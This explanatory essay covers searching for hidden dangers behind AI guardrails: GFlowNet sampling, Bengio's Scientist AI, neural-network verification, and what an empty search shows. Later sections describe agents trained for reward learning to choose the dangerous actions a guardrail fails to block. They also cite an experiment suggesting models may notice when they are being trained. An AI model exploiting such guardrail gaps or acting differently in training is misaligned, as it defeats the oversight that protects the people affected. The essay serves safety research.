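With a reward of prior × likelihood × h, the learned Z estimates the joint probability of the data and the harm. A second GFlowNet trained without h estimates the probability of the data alone. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the average harm probability, but the result will be too low if the first network has missed "impurity".

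### A test on causal graphs

This method suits diagrams of causes and effects because they can be built one arrow at a time. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet to do this, blocking any arrow that would complete a loop. They used one of the earlier, step-by-step training conditions. The reward was the prior multiplied by the likelihood, with no term for harm.

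With five variables there are only 29,281 possible diagrams, so the exact posterior can be calculated. The researchers calculated it for 20 randomly generated networks, with 100 observations from each. The GFlowNet's probabilities for individual arrows and paths correlated strongly with the exact ones. This is good evidence for the method, but it is a weak test of whether the sampler misses modes, because a diagram with a posterior probability of 0.1% hardly affects the probability of any arrow. The sampler could leave out that diagram and still score well.

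The method was also competitive with other methods on simulated networks of 20 variables. Real measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells were much harder. Deleu and colleagues compared the results with a published diagram of 17 arrows, which may itself be incomplete. With 853 measurements from one experimental condition, the method gave a randomly chosen arrow in the diagram a higher probability than one outside it 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The other methods scored between 48% and 55%.

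Experiments that disturbed the cells helped, much as cutting the lamp's power would help at the chemical plant. With 5,400 measurements that included such experiments, the GFlowNet scored 70% and a random-walk sampler scored 66.5%. An exact calculation scored 82%, so approximation still lowered the score noticeably.

The GFlowNet also produced different diagrams that no one can tell apart by observation alone. An assessor needs a method that does this in order to keep both explanations of the lamp and the valve. But the random walk found a group of diagrams that scored higher than any the GFlowNet found. Deleu and colleagues also warn that their method may have trouble as the dataset grows.

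Adding harm to the reward would make training require more computation. In this experiment, a new arrow changed the score of only one variable, so the program could update the reward with little computation. The probability of an explosion usually depends on the whole diagram, so the program would have to recalculate it after each change.

*Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, develops the theory further and still presents causal diagrams as an ideal use for it. Going from sampling plausible diagrams to sampling plausible ones that also predict harm is simple in theory, but the experiments on causal diagrams don't test this step.

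### Lowering the temperature

An assessor who uses the product rule wants the single hypothesis with the largest p × h. On a long list, even that one may rarely come up. If its product is twice that of each of 1,000 others, it gets only 0.2% of the samples. Bengio suggests sampling at a low temperature, which means replacing each reward R with

R^(1/T)

At T = 0.1, the doubled product counts 2^10 = 1,024 times as much as each of the others, and the best hypothesis gets about half the samples. For the reactor, lowering the temperature has this effect:

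| Hypothesis | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stable" | 11% | 3% | 0.2% |
| "Weak cooling" | 22% | 13% | 2% |
| "Impurity" | 55% | 80% | 97% |
| "Breakdown" | 12% | 4% | 0.2% |

Lowering T also makes the hypotheses less varied. At T = 1, 20 draws have an 8% chance of missing "breakdown", the hypothesis under which an explosion is almost certain. At T = 0.25, that chance is 96%. If the draws miss it, an assessor who tests the mixture for contaminants and finds none would have no other hypothesis to test.

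Low temperatures also bring back the near-copies problem. When 100 contaminants replace "impurity", their combined share falls from 55% at T = 1 to 4% at T = 0.5 and 0.003% at T = 0.25, because each contaminant's small product shrinks separately. At T = 0.25, the generator proposes "weak cooling" 87% of the time.

Bengio also mentions annealing, which starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually. This can help the search move away from a poor first guess, but the final draws are as concentrated as any others made at the same low temperature. Keeping the early draws as well takes little extra effort, and they are the most likely to include an unexpected danger.

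### Finding what the generator leaves out

A generator trained only on its own proposals can have a loss near zero and still miss a whole group of hypotheses, because it never visits the routes where the loss would be large. Trajectory balance must hold on every route, so the designers also need to train it on routes it didn't propose. They can use any source, because the condition doesn't depend on how a route was chosen.

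Deleu and colleagues mixed in random steps and stored past steps for reuse. Whitammer and colleagues describe training on a flattened version of the generator, which takes unlikely steps more often. Flattening raises the temperature during training, but the temperature can still be lower later, when the assessor searches for the worst case.

Choosing steps at random rarely produces a complicated hypothesis. If a hypothesis requires five particular steps in order, and each step has 20 options, random choices take 3.2 million attempts on average to find it. If an engineer supplies the first three steps, the average falls to 400.

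Human theories can therefore be a useful starting point. The designers could take a hypothesis from an accident report or a worried engineer, break it down with the backward procedure, and train the generator on the resulting route. The reward would still determine how often the generator proposes it, so a silly theory would waste some computing time without distorting the results. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers' fear that cold would impair the seals would have been an obvious theory to include.

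Seeding mostly helps with dangers people have already imagined. Whitammer and colleagues hope to find others too, because a network that learns how parts combine may generalise to groups of hypotheses it never saw in training. For example, a generator that has learned about contaminants in one vessel might propose them in another. Searches from scattered starting points, like those in Xu's check for missing modes, could supply candidates that people had not thought of and the generator had not proposed.

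### Stories in place of whole models

With the partial explanations, or "stories", that Bengio suggests, the generator would not have to write out a model of the whole chemical plant. A story for the reactor might be "the feed is contaminated, the contaminant makes the hot mixture unstable, and the reactor explodes". If those steps have probabilities of 2%, 45% and 50%, each given the steps before it, the story has a probability of

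0.02 × 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.0045

This equals p × h for "impurity", and calculating it doesn't require a description of the rest of the plant. Because the story doesn't name the contaminant, it covers all 100 of them, and its joint probability still exceeds a threshold of 0.002.

A story's probability is also a lower limit on the average harm probability, since other things could cause an explosion too. Adding the probabilities of several stories gives a higher limit only if no two of the stories can be true together. Longer stories need care because every extra detail lowers the probability and errors in the estimates multiply. If all three estimates above were half their correct values, the calculated probability would be 0.00056 and the story would go unnoticed.

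The weak bound on harm still holds when hypotheses are grouped into stories. If every hypothesis belongs to some story, the product p × h for the true hypothesis can't exceed the total for its story, so the largest story total can replace the largest product in the formula. But one of the stories then has to be "something else", the catch-all that Ord and colleagues found so hard to quantify.

Language models can write stories like this easily. In the 2026 design from Bengio and colleagues, the Explainer puts its suggestions in ordinary language, and a separate Predictor estimates the probability of each. A suggestion for the reactor might be the question "is the feed contaminated in a way that makes the mixture unstable?" The probabilities then combine as

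P(harm) = P(yes) × P(harm | yes) + P(no) × P(harm | no)

For the reactor, that is 0.009 × 0.5 + 0.991 × 0.0037, or about 0.8%. A perfectly consistent Predictor would give the same total whichever question was used, so a bad question would not make its estimate worse. A good question helps an imperfect Predictor, which might have given 0.1% if asked directly about an explosion.

In the design, the system samples answers to the Explainer's questions from the Predictor and averages over them. "Yes" has a probability of only 0.9%, so 20 samples would usually contain no "yes", and the estimate would be 0.4%. For a few important questions, the system could avoid this by calculating both branches, or by sampling "yes" more often and weighting the samples to correct for it.

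*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current frontier language models give consistent probabilities whether they answer directly or average over possible explanations, which they must infer from evidence in the prompt. Earlier work found that language models break simpler rules, such as the rule that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. A large gap between the two answers would be a useful warning for a guardrail. Agreement is weaker evidence of safety, because a model that gives contamination no chance at all can still answer 0.4% both ways.

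A direct way to test how well a language model proposes hypotheses would be to give it the records from before a real accident, then check whether its hypotheses include the true cause and how many are false alarms. The accident would have to be more recent than the model's training data, because a model that has read about the Challenger disaster, for example, will suggest the O-rings from memory.

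### The Scientist AI designs

The Scientist AI programme is the most ambitious plan to use this kind of reasoning as a guardrail. The 2025 proposal argued that AI agents with unchecked freedom to act could lead to misuse or an irreversible loss of human control. It proposed instead a system that predicts what agents will do and what actions will cause, without pursuing goals of its own.

The 2026 paper treats most training text as a record that somebody made a claim, and treats measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts. If someone writes that the Earth is flat, the system learns that the person wrote it and must estimate separately whether it is true. The Explainer must include the truth of each claim among its possible explanations, which automatically brings human theories into the search, including unpopular ones.

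The training must not reward the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor would then have no incentive to use its answers to influence the world, even though it can predict their effects.

The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, compared with abstaining. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the same increase in probability counts for much more when the risk is small. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first answer and release the second, even though the second adds over 1,000 times as much probability of harm.

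The comparison also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice, which may be wrong when someone urgently needs medical advice. Small additions can also accumulate. If 100 answers each add 0.05 and the effects add up, they raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%, even though each answer stays below a threshold of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and assume separately that the whole sequence is safe.

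The paper's theorem about dangerous Predictors does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interacting Predictors. It also depends on dangerous Predictors being rare among those with similar training error.

To illustrate that rarity, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 important messages for each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a real network, the mistakes could have a single cause. A Predictor that had missed how gradual influence harms people might misjudge all of those messages. If 1% of Predictors had that gap, the chance of making all 10,000 mistakes would be close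 to 1%.

### What exists, and what critics doubt

The published case for the Scientist AI is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper lists requirements for converting text into claims and facts but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. It also calls for training the Predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model, though fine-tuning one could provide early evidence. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, describes proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions.

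In one LawZero experiment, existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights could often tell which sentence the researchers had disturbed inside the network. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might recognise that it is in training. This possibility is a reason for concern about current systems, but the experiment didn't test the new design.

Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

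One doubt is that most human writing consists of claims, so the Predictor may never learn what "this is true" means in subjects such as history or psychology. Bengio and colleagues reply that one underlying fact often explains many claims better than a separate explanation for each. They accept that this assumption needs testing, for instance by checking whether the Predictor's answers change when someone paraphrases or translates a question.

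Another objection is that a network may know something that its answers don't reveal. The paper responds that the Explainer has to put its reasons into words, and that training penalises reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. It concedes that this solves only part of the problem, because some internal knowledge may never appear in words.

When Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he raised the criticism that anyone could turn such a predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal. Bengio agreed and said he now intends to build agents this way, by asking the predictor for the probability that an action meets both the user's goal and a safety goal.

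This makes loopholes in the guardrail a bigger concern. Bengio responds that the system will also estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is, and can reject an action when that reliability is low. This should work for questions that the network recognizes as unfamiliar, but it is less convincing for a missing mode, where the network is confidently wrong. LawZero could test this by removing every mention of a known hazard from the training data and checking whether the system's confidence in its answers about that hazard drops.

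## What it means when the search finds nothing

When a search for dangerous hypotheses finds nothing, the assessor can't tell why from the result alone. There may be no plausible hypothesis that predicts harm above the threshold, the search may have missed one, or the true hypothesis may have been outside the space that the search covered.

Readers can easily infer too much from a clean result. The essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* describes a hypothetical charity whose AI agent leaks no donor details in 10,000 tests. Someone could conclude that no leak occurred in those tests, that the agent passed its evaluation, that it will not leak in use, or that it cannot leak. Only a proof could show that it cannot leak, and even predicting how it will behave in use requires evidence that the tests resemble that use.

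### Proving that there is nothing to find

A certificate is a proof that no hypothesis in the plausible set predicts a probability of harm above the threshold. One way to build a certificate is branch and bound, which divides the hypotheses into regions and calculates an upper bound on the probability of harm in each. If a region's bound is at or below the threshold, the method discards the region. Otherwise it splits the region and calculates a bound for each part.

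Suppose an unknown fraction x of the reactor's mixture is a contaminant, which is dangerous only when it reacts with the rest. Each x from 0 to 1 is a plausible hypothesis, and the probability of an explosion is

h = 0.3 × x × (1 − x)

The company accepts probabilities up to 0.1. If x lies between l and u, then x is at most u and 1 − x is at most 1 − l, so h can't exceed 0.3 × u × (1 − l). The table follows the lower half of the range:

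| Region of x | Upper limit on h | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.300 | Split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.150 | Split |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.075 | Discard |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.113 | Split |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.084 | Discard |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.094 | Discard |

The same result holds for the upper half, because swapping x and 1 − x leaves h unchanged. Eleven calculations therefore cover infinitely many hypotheses. The six discarded regions are the certificate, which anyone can check by confirming that the regions cover the whole range and repeating six multiplications.

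The upper limits are too high because they treat x and 1 − x as if both could be large at once. Smaller regions reduce this error. The true maximum is 0.075, at x = 0.5, so a company that accepted at most 0.076 would need many more regions to complete the proof. If it accepted at most 0.07, no proof would exist, and trying x = 0.5 would reveal a dangerous hypothesis.

With a joint threshold of 0.002, the assessor can also discard any region in which no hypothesis has a posterior above 0.002.

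### How far proofs reach in 2026

Engineers already use branch and bound to verify neural networks. They usually keep the network fixed and try to prove that every input in some region gives an acceptable output, for instance that no slight change to a photo's pixels changes the label the network gives it.

A verification method can overestimate the range of a network's outputs if it ignores how intermediate values depend on each other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. A network computes a + b and a − b, then adds the results. The answer is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2, but a method that tracks only the range of each intermediate value gets −4 to 4. Better methods carry formulas in a and b through the layers, which gives the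 exact range here. Exact verification is still NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU unit, which turns negative numbers into zero, so it can take exponential time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition between verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The largest network had 138 million weights, though some of its problems involved changes to a single pixel. In one benchmark of transformers, the type of network behind language models, the designers shrank the networks to at most 76,000 weights because larger ones are hard to verify.

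Even for six networks trained to be provably robust, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, and on 14% of those for the hardest network. The limit was 1,000 seconds per problem. *FocusBranch* (2026), an exact method for proving that changes to a limited number of inputs are harmless, handles networks with up to thousands of neurons and leaves language models to future work.

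AI is making the tools easier to build. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

One benchmark in the competition includes a very small world model. A network generates the view from a taxiing aircraft's camera, given the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent unknown surroundings. A second network uses that view to steer. The verifier treats both networks as a single network with four inputs, so a proof can cover a whole range of surroundings at once. But the proof covers only views that the first network can generate, so if that network never generates a puddle, the proof doesn't cover how the aircraft steers when there is one.

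Language-model agents are much further from this standard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found no method that meets all five of its requirements: never approving an unsafe plan, always reaching a verdict, working at scale, capturing what the rules mean and leaving the agent useful. Automatic translation of rules from ordinary language into logic usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong, so a valid proof may concern the wrong rule. A certificate for Bengio's test would also have to cover every plausible model of the world, and nobody appears to have produced one for a realistic AI agent.

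### What became of "guaranteed safe AI"

In 2024 Bengio hoped that a neural network could construct a branch-and-bound certificate of the maximum probability of harm, and his collaborator David Dalrymple planned to explore this approach. That year, Dalrymple and colleagues published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes an approach that combines a world model, a specification of unacceptable outcomes and a verifier that checks an AI system's behaviour against both.

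Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the idea with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme aimed to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in critical industries. Its leaders hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme needed. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved to building tools and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper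 has become less likely.

The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is now building open-source tools that let AI agents write software and other designs together with proofs that they work. Someone could later use these tools for a gatekeeper, because they separate finding a proof from checking it. An untrusted AI can do the difficult search if a small, trusted program checks the result.

### What clean trials show

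Without a proof, the assessor has to ask how likely the search was to find a danger if there was one. Random testing has a simple answer, called the rule of three. If each trial fails with probability p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

The charity's 10,000 tests found no failures, so we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the agent could still leak donor details about twice a week if it handled 1,000 requests a day.

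The rule requires independent trials that resemble real use. It also works for hypotheses drawn independently from the exact posterior. If none of 3,000 draws is dangerous, the dangerous hypotheses have a combined posterior probability of at most 0.1%, with the same confidence. But if a neural network supplies the draws, the rule only limits how often that network proposes dangerous hypotheses. If the network misses a mode that contains dangerous hypotheses, it will almost never propose those hypotheses.

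The rule does not apply to a directed search, because each step depends on the steps before it. A search that takes 10,000 steps towards the same peak may be worth no more than one random trial, while a search that heads straight for the danger may be worth millions. The assessor can't tell the two apart from the number of steps, and so needs to know the detection rate, meaning how often the search finds a danger that exists.

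Suppose the engineers think there is a 20% chance that some plausible hypothesis predicts disaster. If the search has a detection rate of 90%, an empty result lowers that chance to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

With a detection rate of 50%, it falls only to 11%.

### Planting dangers

An assessor can measure the detection rate by hiding dangerous hypotheses where the search should find them. For the reactor, a separate team could invent 20 contaminants, simulate data that leave each one plausible, and count how many the search finds. The trials are again independent, so if the search finds all 20, its detection rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence. If it finds 18, the lower limit drops to about 72%.

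These figures hold only for dangers like the planted ones. A team that plants only obvious contaminants will overestimate how well its search works, so some should be hard to find. Causes that surprised the investigators of past accidents would be good candidates.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks deliberately trained to make mistakes on 206 chosen inputs. The networks were also trained to behave well on most other inputs, so that ordinary attacks would not find the mistakes. Any verifier that "proves" such a network safe must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

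The 2026 competition included problems of this kind, as well as 100 logic puzzles with known answers. Half of the puzzles have no counterexample. Across the main track, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the tool NeuralSAT and 955 for an early version of a new tool. They eventually want to require verifiers to supply proofs, which would make such mistakes easier to catch.

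A search that doesn't produce a proof can also miss counterexamples that exist. A deliberately basic tool in the competition, which follows gradients to look for counterexamples, found 1,007, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182. The basic tool therefore found at most 85% of the counterexamples, though part of the gap may come from benchmarks it could not handle. On COMPAS, ordinary retraining found less than a quarter of the conflicts that Marx and colleagues found by exact search.

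Both comparisons concern small, well-defined problems. There seem to be no published detection rates for a search over hypotheses about what an AI agent's action will do.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

No search can find a hypothesis outside the space it covers. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their time supported equally well. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that each part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles that carry its traits to the offspring. He did not seriously consider that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. Ruling out rival hypotheses leads to the truth only if the true hypothesis is among those considered, and the historical record suggests that it often isn't.

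The argument applies directly to Bengio's plan. He says that an AI that could express every human theory might still miss hypotheses, but only ones that humans also miss. Stanford is worried about these hypotheses. A simplicity prior also puts them at a disadvantage, because referring to a published theory takes only a few bits, while a new theory has to be spelled out in full.

The philosopher Michael Devitt argued in response that scientists now have better methods, so past failures are a poor guide to present ones. Stanford replied that peer review and dependence on large grants may make modern scientists more conservative. Another response is that new theories usually agree with the old ones wherever people have tested them. That is reassuring when a company runs its reactor as usual, but less so when it is about to run the reactor hotter than ever before.

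A search over all computer programs would include theories nobody has thought of, but the prior probabilities of those theories may be too low for any practical search to find them.

Stanford's argument doesn't establish how probable an unconceived danger is. An industry could make a rough estimate from its accident reports by counting how often the cause was missing from the earlier hazard analysis. If it was missing in 3 of 30 accidents, an assessor should allow for about a tenth of the risk to come from causes the analysis doesn't list. Ammann suggests monitoring whether new observations still fit the model. This can reveal a missing hypothesis in time to prevent serious harm, provided the first observation that doesn't fit is itself harmless.

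### Small errors that hide a danger

A search can consider roughly the right scenario and still miss it because some details are slightly wrong. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) proves that for many models of continuous quantities, an arbitrarily small change to the model can produce almost any posterior conclusion.

Suppose a sensor records the reactor's temperature to a thousandth of a degree and shows 84.217 °C. Under "impurity", the readings spread evenly over 10 degrees, so each has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If we alter "impurity" to make this one reading impossible and the others very slightly more likely, the rule of three implies that it would normally take about 30,000 readings to notice the missing value. But because the sensor did show 84.217 °C, the posterior of "impurity" falls from 0.009 to zero, and the search finds nothing.

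An obvious objection is that nobody would write such a hypothesis without seeing the reading first. The theorem describes the worst of all nearby models. An honest mistake is unlikely to leave a gap in exactly the wrong place, and a small error that repeats is more realistic. If "impurity" gives each of 1,000 readings a probability 1% too low, its likelihood for the full set is about 23,000 times too low.

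Using less precise data helps. If the sensor rounded to whole degrees, each reading would have a probability of about 10%, and removing one would no longer be a small change. In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2019) use the probability that a hypothesis would produce data close to the observed data, rather than identical to it. This is roughly equivalent to raising the likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, the 23,000-fold error shrinks to less than threefold. This also weakens genuine evidence, so more hypotheses stay plausible and the search becomes more cautious.

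### When the agent learns what the guardrail misses

A guardrail that misses few dangers in tests can still fail badly when an agent chooses its actions to get past it. Suppose 1,000 of an agent's 10,000 possible actions are dangerous, and the guardrail blocks 99% of those. It approves the 9,000 safe actions and 10 dangerous ones. An agent that chose among these at random would pick a dangerous action about 0.1% of the time. But if the 10 dangerous actions earn the most reward, an agent that maximises reward will pick one every time.

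Training that rewards profitable, approved actions favours whatever the guardrail misses, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. With exact posteriors, the agent would gain nothing by choosing its actions cleverly, because the bound from Bengio and colleagues covers every action at once. The loopholes come from errors in the network that approximates the posteriors.

Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. But the agent could still benefit from actions whose real effects differ from those in the formal model.

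Testers should train an agent against the guardrail, then use a slower, independent method to examine the actions the guardrail approves. They should also examine whole tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

Designers can also limit how often an agent can retry, because even a tiny chance of approving a dangerous proposal adds up over many attempts.

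### Reporting an empty search

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) asks whether a proof is sound, whether the tool that produced it is fit for the job, and whether the verified model matches the real system. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that a proof's assumptions and limits are what make it meaningful. A search without a proof needs at least as much explanation. The assessor should state:

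- the action, the harm event and the threshold
- the data, the prior, the hypotheses covered and the rule for calling them plausible
- whether the result is a proof, a proof attempt that ran out of time or a search that found nothing
- how the search worked, when it stopped, and how many planted dangers of what kinds it found
- which dangers the search left out, with a rough estimate of the risk from those nobody has thought of
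- whether the agent that proposed the action could have learned from the guardrail's earlier decisions.

For the reactor, part of the report might read: "We looked for contaminants that would give the hotter setting more than a 10% chance of causing an explosion, and found none. This does not prove the setting is safe. The same search missed two of 20 planted contaminants, both of which react with the vessel's lining, and we did not consider a failure of the relief valve." A manager who reads this knows to have someone test the lining and inspect the valve before using the hotter setting.
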